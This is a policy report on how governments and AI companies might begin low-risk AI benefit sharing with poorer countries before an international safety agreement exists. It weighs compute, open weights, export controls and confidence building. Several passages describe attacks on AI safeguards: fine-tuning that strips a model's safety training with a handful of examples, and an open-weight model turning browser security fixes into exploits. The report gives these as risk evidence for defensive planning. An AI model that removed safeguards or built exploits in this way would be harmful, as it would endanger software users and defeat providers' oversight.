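# Starting Low-Risk AI Benefit Sharing Before a Comprehensive International Agreement

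## What AI benefit sharing is and what a comprehensive agreement would add

AI benefit sharing means deliberately supporting and speeding up other countries' access to the economic or wider social gains from artificial intelligence. The most advanced general-purpose models come from companies in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China. Governments, United Nations bodies and some AI companies have called for these gains to be shared more widely, and some want to tie that sharing to an international agreement on AI safety and security. No such agreement exists, but a ministry, an AI company or a development bank can pay for useful projects this year, such as a fibre-optic line, a tool that helps farmers spot crop disease, or cloud credits for a university. The question is whether to fund such projects now or wait until states have agreed on terms.

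In this report, a *comprehensive agreement* is a negotiated international arrangement that combines obligations on AI safety and security, ways to check compliance, and terms for sharing benefits. *Early sharing* is benefit sharing that begins before such an agreement exists. *Held-back benefits* are those that a government or company reserves for states that join a comprehensive agreement. *Frontier AI states* are countries that host the developers of the most advanced models. The usual recipients are *low- and middle-income countries*, which fall below the World Bank's high-income threshold (an annual national income of about $14,000 per person in 2023).

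### What a country or company can share

The definition of benefit sharing above follows *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as fair distribution "under conditions of safety", and makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of its pillars. A programme with no safety terms would hardly count as benefit sharing under that definition. The broader definition better suits a question about timing because it leaves open whether safety terms are introduced with the sharing or after it.

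Dennis and colleagues distinguish three forms of AI benefit sharing: sharing the resources that go into AI systems, access to the finished systems, and the money made from them.

Development resources include compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models), data, skilled people, and know-how about training methods. For example, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks and donors help pay for computing time at institutions in low- and middle-income countries that adapt AI systems for public use. Each of these resources is worth much less without the others. A university gains very little from free compute if nobody there can use it. Compute also raises a security problem because AI is *dual-use*, meaning it can be used for both civilian benefit and serious harm. Chips used to adapt a medical model can also help train a dangerous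 one.

Sharing access means letting people use an existing system free or at a lower price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest group of countries. Companies could instead set prices by local income, as Netflix and Microsoft already do for other products. How access is provided matters as much as the price. Under *structured access*, people use a model through a service that its provider controls and can limit, monitor or withdraw. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. The two methods differ in *revocability*, the extent to which a giver can take a benefit back.

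Financial proceeds are the most flexible form, since recipients can spend money on anything, not just AI. The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause of 2019, under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits above some very high threshold, possibly a noticeable fraction of world output. Dennis and colleagues see serious obstacles, starting with companies' duties to their shareholders. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns and a promise that the surplus would go to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon that model. Such a clause also pays out nothing until a windfall arrives, so it offers little to a ministry that wants to act this year.

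### Trade, aid and power sharing

Many of AI's benefits spread without anyone intending to share them. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish passive distribution through markets from proactive mechanisms. Only the proactive kind is benefit sharing, so a firm in Nairobi that pays the list price for a chatbot is just trading. Trade may spread many of the benefits anyway. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight language models, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times, and prices for using leading models were falling fast. Dennis and colleagues accept that deliberate sharing could prove redundant for this reason.

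But they also report that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and cheap software doesn't help people who can't reach it. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with AI's economic effects, similarly argues that cheap goods do not by themselves make a place prosperous, since smartphones are now common in villages where houses have dirt floors and no sanitation. If that is right, deliberate effort can add the most in places and sectors where customers cannot pay for what AI requires.

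Aid and benefit sharing overlap. A donor who pays for a rural network so that clinics can use AI tools is doing both. A company that lowers its AI prices in poorer countries shares benefits without giving aid, while a government that pays for road repairs abroad gives only aid. The two may also differ morally. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which would make sharing something that people are owed. It adds that technology often helps people in severe need better than money does, since aid money tends to come with conditions and distortions, and it cites the effects of telephones in low-income countries. But telephones spread largely through ordinary sales, so the example is better evidence for the value of the technology than for the value of giving it away.

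For a negotiator, the most important distinction is between benefit sharing and *power sharing*. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might offer other states, separates the two by their effect on the balance of power between giver and recipient. Benefit sharing leaves that balance roughly as it was, while power sharing strengthens the recipient enough to change it. Monitored use of an American model is benefit sharing, whereas giving another state the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology, or a veto over how a developer releases its systems is power sharing. The essay acknowledges that the line is blurry, since a very large payment that the giver cannot take back starts to look like power sharing too.

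The essay draws the line there because ordinary benefits may not be enough to secure large concessions. A state that gives up its own advanced AI programme for subsidised access has to trust that the access will continue, while its partner keeps the technology and grows stronger. Such a state might reasonably ask for some control as well. Asking for a say in the rules is different from asking for a share of the gains. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also make this distinction, defining their moral claim to cover material benefit but not a right to decide how a technology is governed. Developing countries are openly demanding a say, as Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported from the United Nations in September 2026. Even a generous programme of cloud credits or rural broadband does not meet that demand.

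### Why givers and recipients want different things

Dennis and colleagues describe three kinds of motive for benefit sharing. The first is inclusive growth, which means bringing higher productivity and better health care, schooling and farming to countries that would otherwise get them late. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A frontier AI state may want allies or a larger market for its companies. It may also want cooperation on safety, and so offer benefits to countries that adopt common standards or to rivals that might otherwise race to build risky systems.

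These motives can support the same project for a while and later conflict. Suppose an American company offers a health ministry a subsidised diagnostic model that runs on the company's servers. If clinics improve within months, anyone who cares chiefly about growth should be pleased. Someone who cares about self-determination will notice that the ministry cannot alter the model, and that the company or its government could withdraw it once the clinics rely on it. An official in Washington may see that dependence as an advantage. Dennis and colleagues note that influence over the recipient can be seen as either a danger or a benefit.

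If the ministry instead receives an open-weight model and its own servers, it gains control, but the giver can no longer stop misuse or use *conditionality*, which means making a benefit depend on something the recipient does or refrains from doing. The choice of model can ease this conflict but not remove it. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the think-tank network that advises the G7, favors small, efficient models because they reduce dependence on scarce compute and make access more reliable over time. Wiaterek and Snoeij doubt that the parties will settle the conflict evenly. They think US-China rivalry shapes who gets what, and that the aim of empowering poorer countries barely influences decisions.

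### What an agreement would contain, and why it is slow

Of the motives for benefit sharing, the geopolitical one leads towards a comprehensive agreement, because it treats access to benefits as a reason for states to accept limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that researchers and campaigners had made since 2023. Most set a threshold, usually an amount of computation used in training, above which developers would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and show that they manage risk properly. Auditors would examine the developers, and some system of *verification* would check that the parties were keeping their commitments. The design also includes incentives to join, such as benefit sharing.

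A comprehensive agreement could add to existing support, such as training courses and grants, mainly by giving recipient countries a firmer promise that it will continue. A country that receives cloud credits today has little beyond the provider's word for that. Frontier AI states could gain assurance about what others are building. Signing an agreement would not guarantee either benefit. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the continued enforcement of early benefit-sharing promises among the problems that would remain even if states negotiated in good faith.

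Reaching a comprehensive agreement is slow for several reasons, starting with disagreement about the rules. The training thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Tests of models are also immature. In 2024 the British government's AI safety institute said that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Divergent national policies, economic rivalry, and the work of negotiating and ratifying a treaty add further delay.

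Verification is probably the hardest part of a comprehensive agreement. A state that limits its own AI development puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals secretly carry on, so it has reason to refuse unless it can check on them. For that reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes verification central to its draft agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The last three could start with relatively little preparation. States could probably evade the technical methods until engineers made substantial progress,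 and in July 2025 many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, so extra money can speed it up only so far, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends starting early.

Training programmes and cloud-credit schemes don't require the United States and China to trust each other's claims. A training programme needs a budget, teachers and a venue. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that China had pledged 5,000 AI training and research places for developing countries over five years, which it could do without first settling how data centres would be inspected. A cloud-credit scheme needs a contract with a provider, who can see roughly how customers use the service and can close their accounts.

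### GovAI's advice: start small and keep talking

Dennis and colleagues advise governments, companies and multilateral institutions to begin low-risk, high-potential forms of sharing immediately, without waiting for larger, more difficult schemes. At the same time, they want forums where states can discuss what recipients want from larger arrangements, which safeguards would limit shared risks without undermining sovereignty, and what assurances frontier AI states and companies can give.

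They argue that starting low-risk projects early can improve people's lives now, build trust between participating states, help participants learn something about how to share benefits, and make more ambitious efforts possible later.

The paper's first main example of low-risk sharing is digital infrastructure. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and one study of the region found that 47% of city dwellers were connected, compared with 12% of people in rural areas. Most other kinds of AI benefit sharing require cables, cellular towers and affordable devices, which are useful even to people who never use AI. Frontier AI states would also gain from paying for this infrastructure, since new networks bring their companies new customers. The second example is narrow applications for health care, farming and public services, which raise fewer dual-use concerns than general-purpose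 systems do. To support these, the paper suggests prizes, advance commitments to buy successful products, and technical help for the governments that would use them. It gives no formal test of what counts as low-risk, and this part of its advice is mainly for those who want to promote growth and development. A government that sees benefits chiefly as something to bargain with would have to weigh what it gives up by sharing early.

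The recommendation rests on analysis, not on a comparison of cases in which sharing came first with cases in which states settled the rules first. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme and the vaccine alliance Gavi appear only as models for a bargain or a funding scheme. The welfare argument does not need that comparison, because a clinic with a working connection is better off whatever diplomats later agree. The claims about trust, learning and later cooperation are predictions, and they depend heavily on how long a programme lasts. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes most current projects as phased assistance that lacks continuous institutional support and ways to pass on knowledge. A project that closes when its grant runs out may still have helped people, but it leaves behind few officials who remember what worked.

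## Judging which forms of sharing are low-risk

A government that wants to start with low-risk projects has to decide which projects qualify. The two kinds that Dennis and colleagues recommend, digital infrastructure and narrow applications, are a starting point, but a broad category can hold very different things. "Compute" covers a few hours of cloud time for a crop-disease tool, and also a cluster large enough to train a language model. It is more useful to judge a specific offer, with a known recipient, size and method of delivery. Five questions cover most of what matters:

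1. Does the benefit make serious misuse easier?
2. Does it strengthen a competitor at the frontier?
3. Can someone divert it to another use or another user?
4. Can the giver withdraw it?
5. Could the recipient get the same thing anyway?

### How the five questions work

Serious misuse means using AI to cause harm on a large scale or across borders, such as by developing a biological weapon, attacking a hospital network, or carrying out mass surveillance. Assessments should compare what sharing would enable with what a malicious person could already do. A translation tool might help a fraudster write better emails, but many free tools already do this.

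If sharing strengthens a frontier competitor, the giver can lose its strategic lead. Sharing can also make everyone less safe, since developers who face more competition may feel pressure to cut testing short. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes between advancing the whole frontier through joint work and helping one rival catch up. A state may object to only one of these effects. Most low- and middle-income countries are far from the frontier, so the practical worry is usually that a benefit will reach a competitor through them.

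That would happen through diversion, in which the recipient puts the benefit to a different use, or someone else buys it, steals it or logs in to it remotely. Chips are the clearest case. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. A tool that reads chest X-rays is much harder to repurpose.

Some benefits are easier to withdraw than others. A provider can close a cloud account in minutes. Recovering hardware from another country requires cooperation, as the United States learned when it had to recover uranium fuel it had supplied to reactors abroad. Nobody can take back published model weights or a skill someone has learned. Even a revocable benefit can have permanent effects, because a customer whose account is closed still has any model it has already trained and downloaded.

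Availability needs the most care, because "they could get it elsewhere" can be used to justify sharing almost anything. Availability also varies between people. A rural clinic may be unable to afford a service that a criminal group can already buy with a credit card. Subsidising the service for the clinic then does a lot of good and adds very little risk. If the clinic could easily buy the service too, the subsidy would still be safe but would do almost no good.

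A benefit that would do little harm even in the wrong hands is low-risk, whether or not the giver can take it back. One that could do moderate harm is low-risk only if the giver can monitor its use and cut off access. One that could do serious harm and can't be recalled is not low-risk, unless the people who might misuse it already have something just as good.

### Ten options compared

The ratings below assume a programme of ordinary aid size and a recipient with no frontier developer of its own.

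| Option | Easier misuse? | Stronger competitor? | Divertible? | Withdrawable? | Available anyway? | Rating and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity and power | Slightly, like any internet access | No, unless it feeds a large data centre | Yes, but most other uses are welcome | Hardly | Often not, in poor or rural areas | Low: there is little reason to want it back |
| Training for people | Little, for general skills | Little, though graduates may join frontier firms | Yes, people change jobs | No | Partly, through online courses | Low, if courses leave out hazardous specialisms |
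| Datasets | Depends on content | Little, for local data | Yes, copying is easy | No | Yes, if already public | Low for speech or crop data, high for data on dangerous pathogens |
| Narrow applications, such as a diagnostic tool | Little | No | With difficulty | Yes if hosted, no if installed | Often not in local languages | Low: few harmful uses |
| Structured access to a general model | Some | Little, though rivals can train on its answers | Yes, through shared accounts | Yes | Yes, for those who can pay | Low with monitoring and limits |
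| Compute for running models | Some, depending on the model | Some, at large scale | Yes, to training or resale | Yes in the cloud, hardly if shipped | Yes, at market price | Low in modest, monitored amounts |
| Compute for training | Some, more at scale | Yes, at scale | Yes | Future use only | Small amounts yes, large amounts rarely | Case by case: size and user decide it |
| Open weights | Yes, for a highly capable model | Yes, rivals can study and extend it | Yes, to anyone | No | Yes, if equally good models are public | Low only when the model adds little to what is public |
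| Training know-how | Some, at the frontier | Yes, if the rival has chips | Yes | No | Published methods yes, trade secrets no | High for frontier methods, low for published ones |
| Cash | Little, directly | Little, at aid scale | Yes, completely | Only payments not yet made | Sometimes, from other donors | Low in ordinary amounts with audits |

Connectivity scores poorly on diversion and withdrawal but is still rated low-risk, because a village that uses its new connection to watch football videos harms nobody. The risk of cash depends on what the recipient buys, so a grant for school laptops and a grant large enough for a data centre should be rated separately.

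Sharing training know-how has perhaps the worst balance of benefit and risk. A poor country that lacks compute and good data gains little from a frontier company's methods, while a well-equipped rival that obtained them could use them at once. Safety know-how can be an exception. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the United States could share these designs because both sides gained from fewer accidents and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. They think research on verification and shared protocols may offer similar opportunities in AI.

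The larger danger with training courses is that trainees will move abroad, so even a safe course could mostly help foreign employers. According to a figure cited by Dennis and colleagues, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there in 2022.

Recipients face a risk that the five questions do not cover. Bucknall and colleagues warn that when rivals build infrastructure together, one partner could plant a backdoor in it. A country that accepts a foreign network or data centre has reason to check for backdoors too. It also depends on the provider, a problem that the programme's design should address.

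### Settings that change the rating

A provider can change how risky most of these options are. Suppose a health ministry wants help from a language model. The safest version is a narrow tool that answers only questions about dosage, and the riskiest is unrestricted use of the provider's newest general model. Many useful versions fall between these two.

The first choice is how broad a tool to share. A provider can evaluate a narrow tool more thoroughly because there is less to test. But many tools described as narrow are general models with added instructions. If a user can get a dosage assistant to write malicious code, the ministry that received it effectively has a general model. The provider should test what the tool can do when someone tries to bypass its restrictions, as well as how it performs in its intended uses.

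The provider can also offer an older model. A model a generation or more behind the best may still summarise patient notes well, and outsiders have had longer to find its weaknesses. Recipients give up more when they need it for tasks that older models do badly, such as work in a language with little training data.

Monitoring can range from live review of requests to occasional audits. It helps only if somebody acts on the results. It also reduces the recipient's privacy, since a foreign company that reads a health ministry's requests may see information about patients. An agreement to keep logs inside the country and release them only when there is evidence of misuse would give the ministry more control but slow the provider's response.

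Limits on output block certain answers, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. They work much better if users cannot retrain the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They did this through OpenAI's paid service as well as on an open-weight model. So a provider that offers fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) has to either screen the data and test the result or turn the feature off.

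The speed and volume of access matter because some harms require many requests in a short time. A few hundred requests a day are enough for a person to get advice, while millions would let them run a fleet of automated agents that probe networks for weaknesses, or collect enough answers to train a competing model. A cap set somewhat above a clinic's real needs would not interfere with its work.

The main choice when sharing compute is whether people use it to run models or to train them. Running an existing model gives users only the capabilities it already has, while training can produce new ones. This distinction has become less reassuring, because extra computation while a model is answering improves its reasoning, as Dennis and colleagues note, and hardware has improved quickly at this kind of work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity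 to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A limit on chips or operations will therefore understate how much agent work people can get from newer hardware.

How a provider sells cloud compute also affects how much it can see and control. Some services rent out virtual machines on which customers can run almost anything, while others supply ready-made tools for building applications. The ready-made tools give experts less freedom, but they suit small teams better and make it harder to start an unapproved training run. On either kind of service, providers could classify workloads to check that a customer who asked for compute to run a model is not training one.

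### What 1,000 chips can do

Rules about compute usually depend on a number of operations, so it helps to see where that number comes from. Take a shared pool of 1,000 chips for a regional university network. Each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. A 90-day project lasts 7,776,000 seconds. The total is

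1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, publishes estimates of the compute used to train well-known models. The last two columns compare those estimates with the pool.

| Model | Developer and release | Estimated training operations | Multiple of the 90-day project | Time the pool would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
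| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 160 | 40 years |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 21 | 5 years |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.9 | 5.5 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.4 | 4 months |

Epoch calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative and is more confident about the two Chinese models. Companies have disclosed little about newer frontier runs. Anthropic did state in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and often considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post pointed out that the strongest models could still have used more. The 90-day project would supply about 3% of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

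The pool looks harmless compared with the largest American training runs, but not compared with those behind Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about as well on Epoch's index of general capability, with roughly 1/86 of the estimated compute. A team that had the whole pool to itself for six months would have enough compute to train a model of that class. It would still need the data, the engineers and the many trial runs that the estimates leave out. A university network is unlikely to have the resources for these, but a company that gained control of the pool might.

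Fine-tuning is a bigger concern, because someone else has already done the most compute-intensive part of the training. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a token is a word or part of a word). One of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models uses 22 billion parameters at a time. Training it further on a billion tokens, or several thousand books, would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. At the speed assumed above, the pool could do that in less than six minutes. Real projects are less efficient, but even if the job took a hundred times longer, it would finish in around nine hours.

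Most such projects would serve the programme's purpose, such as adapting a model to Amharic or to local farming conditions. But the same few minutes could be used to specialise a model in attacks on industrial control systems, and a limit on total operations would not prevent it. Gomes makes a similar criticism of the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute. A cap on operations is a reasonable guard against someone building a new frontier model on donated chips, but to guard against misuse, the provider also has to know who is using the pool, which models they load, and what they train them on.

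### How the United States now classifies compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the US Commerce Department, addressed some of these questions in November 2026 with a rule on exports of advanced AI chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). US rules already required a licence to send such chips to companies headquartered in China, and the Bureau had confirmed in May that this included their operations in other countries. But a Chinese company could still rent the chips over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a significant volume of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

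The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip in the example above scores about 16,000 at 16 bits, so 750 of them reach the threshold and the full pool exceeds it. A Chinese company would therefore need a US government licence before using the whole pool, even though the pool would take decades to train Grok 4.

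Several details of the rule follow the same logic as the five questions. The Bureau is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because it considers that narrow use less of a threat. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving restricted customers after the chips arrive, and operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work across linked sites.

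The Bureau sees a high risk of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, most of which are middle-income countries that a benefit-sharing programme might well include. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, unless the company receiving them has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports. A donor to a shared pool would therefore find it easier to buy a Brazilian university time in an American company's data centre in São Paulo than to give it chips. Buying time is also easier to monitor and withdraw, but it leaves the university with less control.

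The rule reflects how one government weighs its own security, rather than a neutral measurement of danger. The Bureau decides applications for remote access case by case, so requiring a licence does not mean that it considers a project harmful. Its policy has also both loosened and tightened within a year. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that in January 2026 the Bureau eased its policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review under strict conditions. The November rule tightened remote access but also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was never enforced and would have created a worldwide licensing system. The cancellation also removed a control on exports of model weights. None of these changes means that the chips or weights became more or less dangerous. A planner needs to check the legal position and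 the risk separately, and to check both again before each shipment.

### Why a low-risk rating expires

AI changes fast enough to make a careful risk rating too strict or too lenient within months. Capabilities that only a few companies offer today soon become publicly available, which makes restricting them less important. Epoch AI found that, from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap is a little wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that Britain's AI safety institute had estimated four to seven months. If those gaps hold, a provider that restricts a hosted model because of its hacking ability gains perhaps half a year before anyone can download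 a similar one.

Meanwhile, the AI models people can download are becoming more dangerous. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and exploit it in the meantime. This used to take skill and time. Epoch tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do it. The model turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Firefox has more than 200 million users. This controlled test shows that criminals no longer need access to a closed model or much money to develop such attacks, though it does not show how often they do so.

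A planner who approved "hosting for open-weight models" in 2025 probably had chatbots and translation in mind, but by late 2026 the same approval would cover a system that writes browser attacks. Hosted services also change, often without any decision by the recipient, because the provider replaces the model behind them. Limits on compute become outdated in two ways. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed pool makes up a shrinking share of a frontier run. But better methods let the same pool produce a more capable model than it could a year earlier.

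Each risk rating should have an expiry date. Six months is a sensible default while open models trail the leading models by about that long, with an earlier review if the provider changes the model, the allocation grows, new users join, or a test reveals a dangerous ability. After a bad review, the provider can restrict or end access to hosted services and cloud credits. Open weights, datasets and shipped chips can't be taken back, so a bad review can only stop the next delivery. They should therefore face a stricter test at the start, based on what people might do with them over several years.

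### The dispute over open weights

Open weights are the hardest case because they shift the most control from the provider to the recipient. A university that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government objects. For many countries, open weights are the only realistic way to have an AI system of their own. Research that Gomes cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs.

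The case against this form of sharing is that a mistake is permanent, and built-in safeguards do not make up for that. Britain's AI safety institute found in 2025 that training on a few dozen examples could remove those safeguards in minutes, as Gomes also reports.

Gomes argues that restriction can nevertheless make things worse, because people with no supervised way to get what they need will turn to foreign providers with fewer rules, smuggled chips, or unmonitored tools, and the authorities will see less than before. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools.

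These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that developers or ministries who lose access to an open model end up doing something more dangerous. The smugglers were evading controls on chips, and the office workers were ignoring their employers. A downloaded model is also already unsupervised, so someone who moves from open weights to an obscure foreign service has not left a monitored system. The argument is much stronger against cutting people off from hosted services, because the provider can then no longer monitor them.

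Gomes prefers to allow wide distribution of weights and build controls into the chips that run them. An early programme can't rely on this because much of the hardware is unproven and billions of dollars' worth of older chips are already in use. Gomes also describes an intermediate option, subsidised access to monitored cloud services, and expects it to keep more activity where auditors can see it. This is a good argument for funding structured access, but a weaker one for publishing new weights.

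Much of the disagreement goes away when helping people use weights that are already public is treated as a separate decision. If a hospital gets servers, local-language data and technical help to run a year-old open model, patients may benefit a great deal, while a criminal who could download the model anyway gains almost nothing. This help can count as low-risk if the servers are secure and it does not include removing safeguards.

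The other decision is whether to publish a model that is more capable than anything already available. Publishing one gives every malicious user a more capable tool, and nobody can undo the release. Holding back can help even if another developer releases an equivalent within months, because that can be enough time to repair a good deal of vulnerable software. Equivalents do often appear that quickly at the pace of 2026, partly because developers keep releasing such models. A first programme doesn't need to take this risk, because existing open models can do most of what a clinic, a school or a farm advisory service would need.

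## Deciding whether to share before an agreement exists

A low-risk project can still be a mistake if the giver could have traded it for something more valuable. A government that has found a low-risk project therefore has three options for when to start it. Under *sharing first*, the government starts at once and leaves general rules for later. Under *interim sharing*, it starts while states negotiate, on temporary terms that an agreement would replace. Under *agreement first*, it shares the benefit only with states that have joined the agreement. Governments have tried versions of all three, in civil nuclear technology, in ozone and climate policy, and in dealing with pathogens and the deep seabed.

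A donor can share different benefits at different stages. It might pay for rural cables now, offer monitored access to a model during talks, and reserve large amounts of compute for states that sign an agreement.

### What an early start can achieve

The main reason to start early is that people need help now. If a diagnostic tool would help 20,000 patients a year and negotiations take five years, waiting means 100,000 people go without it, and no later treaty can make that up to them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh illustrate the harm delay can do with the history of forceps. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. After the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar design in 1723, forceps became standard practice within a decade. The Chamberlens were protecting their business,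 but the delay would have harmed mothers and babies just as much if treaty negotiations had caused it.

AI seldom makes as decisive a difference as forceps did. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that most ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary to secure anyone's human rights, though they think this could change. The welfare argument for sharing is strong for a screening tool in a district without a radiologist, but weak for a chatbot that helps officials draft letters.

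Some projects also have to come first because others depend on them. Model access is worth little without a network, which can take years to build. A giver that starts on cables and power early still has the benefits it is holding back, and they become more valuable because the recipient will be able to use them.

Early projects also show what works. Businesses already use this method. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models firms that place a trial order or run a pilot with a supplier in a developing country before trusting it with a large project. The trial tests whether the supplier can do the work, not whether it is honest. A first AI programme could similarly show whether a ministry can maintain its servers and whether anyone reads the usage logs. These lessons are fairly narrow, since a pilot with an X-ray tool, for example, would teach negotiators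 almost nothing about verifying a limit on training frontier models.

Finally, a programme can show that the giver keeps its word, which recipients have reason to doubt. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded that target in 2023. Several years of cloud credits that arrived on time would be better evidence than another pledge. But a giver that stops early damages its record and can leave recipients who planned around its help more vulnerable than before.

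### The theory of starting small

The idea that small, kept promises can prepare the way for larger ones goes back to the Cold War. In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood devised a method called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) gives ten rules for it. One side picks a small step that leaves its security intact, announces it in advance, and invites the other side to respond in some way. It then takes the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. If the other side responds in kind, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, the first side keeps taking steps of about the same size for a considerable time.

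Several of the rules suit benefit sharing. Steps should be easy to verify and should vary in kind and place so that the giver doesn't weaken its position in any one field. The invitation to respond should not sound like a demand, because Osgood thought that responding voluntarily did the most to soften a rival's attitude. He also warned against mixing conciliatory steps with threats, since each makes the other less believable. A government that announces free training courses in the same week as new export controls may get little credit for the courses.

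Osgood's main real-world example began on 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he had ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of Kennedy's speech, according to the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), but by autumn the exchange was stalling. West Germany objected, an election year was approaching, and the Soviets had begun to propose steps of their own, which Washington would have had to match. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The episode shows that a one-sided step can draw a quick response, but it is weak evidence for the full method, because nobody was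 deliberately following it and both sides had been badly frightened by the Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn.

Osgood explained the response mostly through psychology. Later theorists asked what a step can prove when the other side is calculating and may be pretending. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that costly signals can reassure a partner if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. A gesture that an untrustworthy state would also gladly make doesn't show that the state making it is trustworthy. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects.

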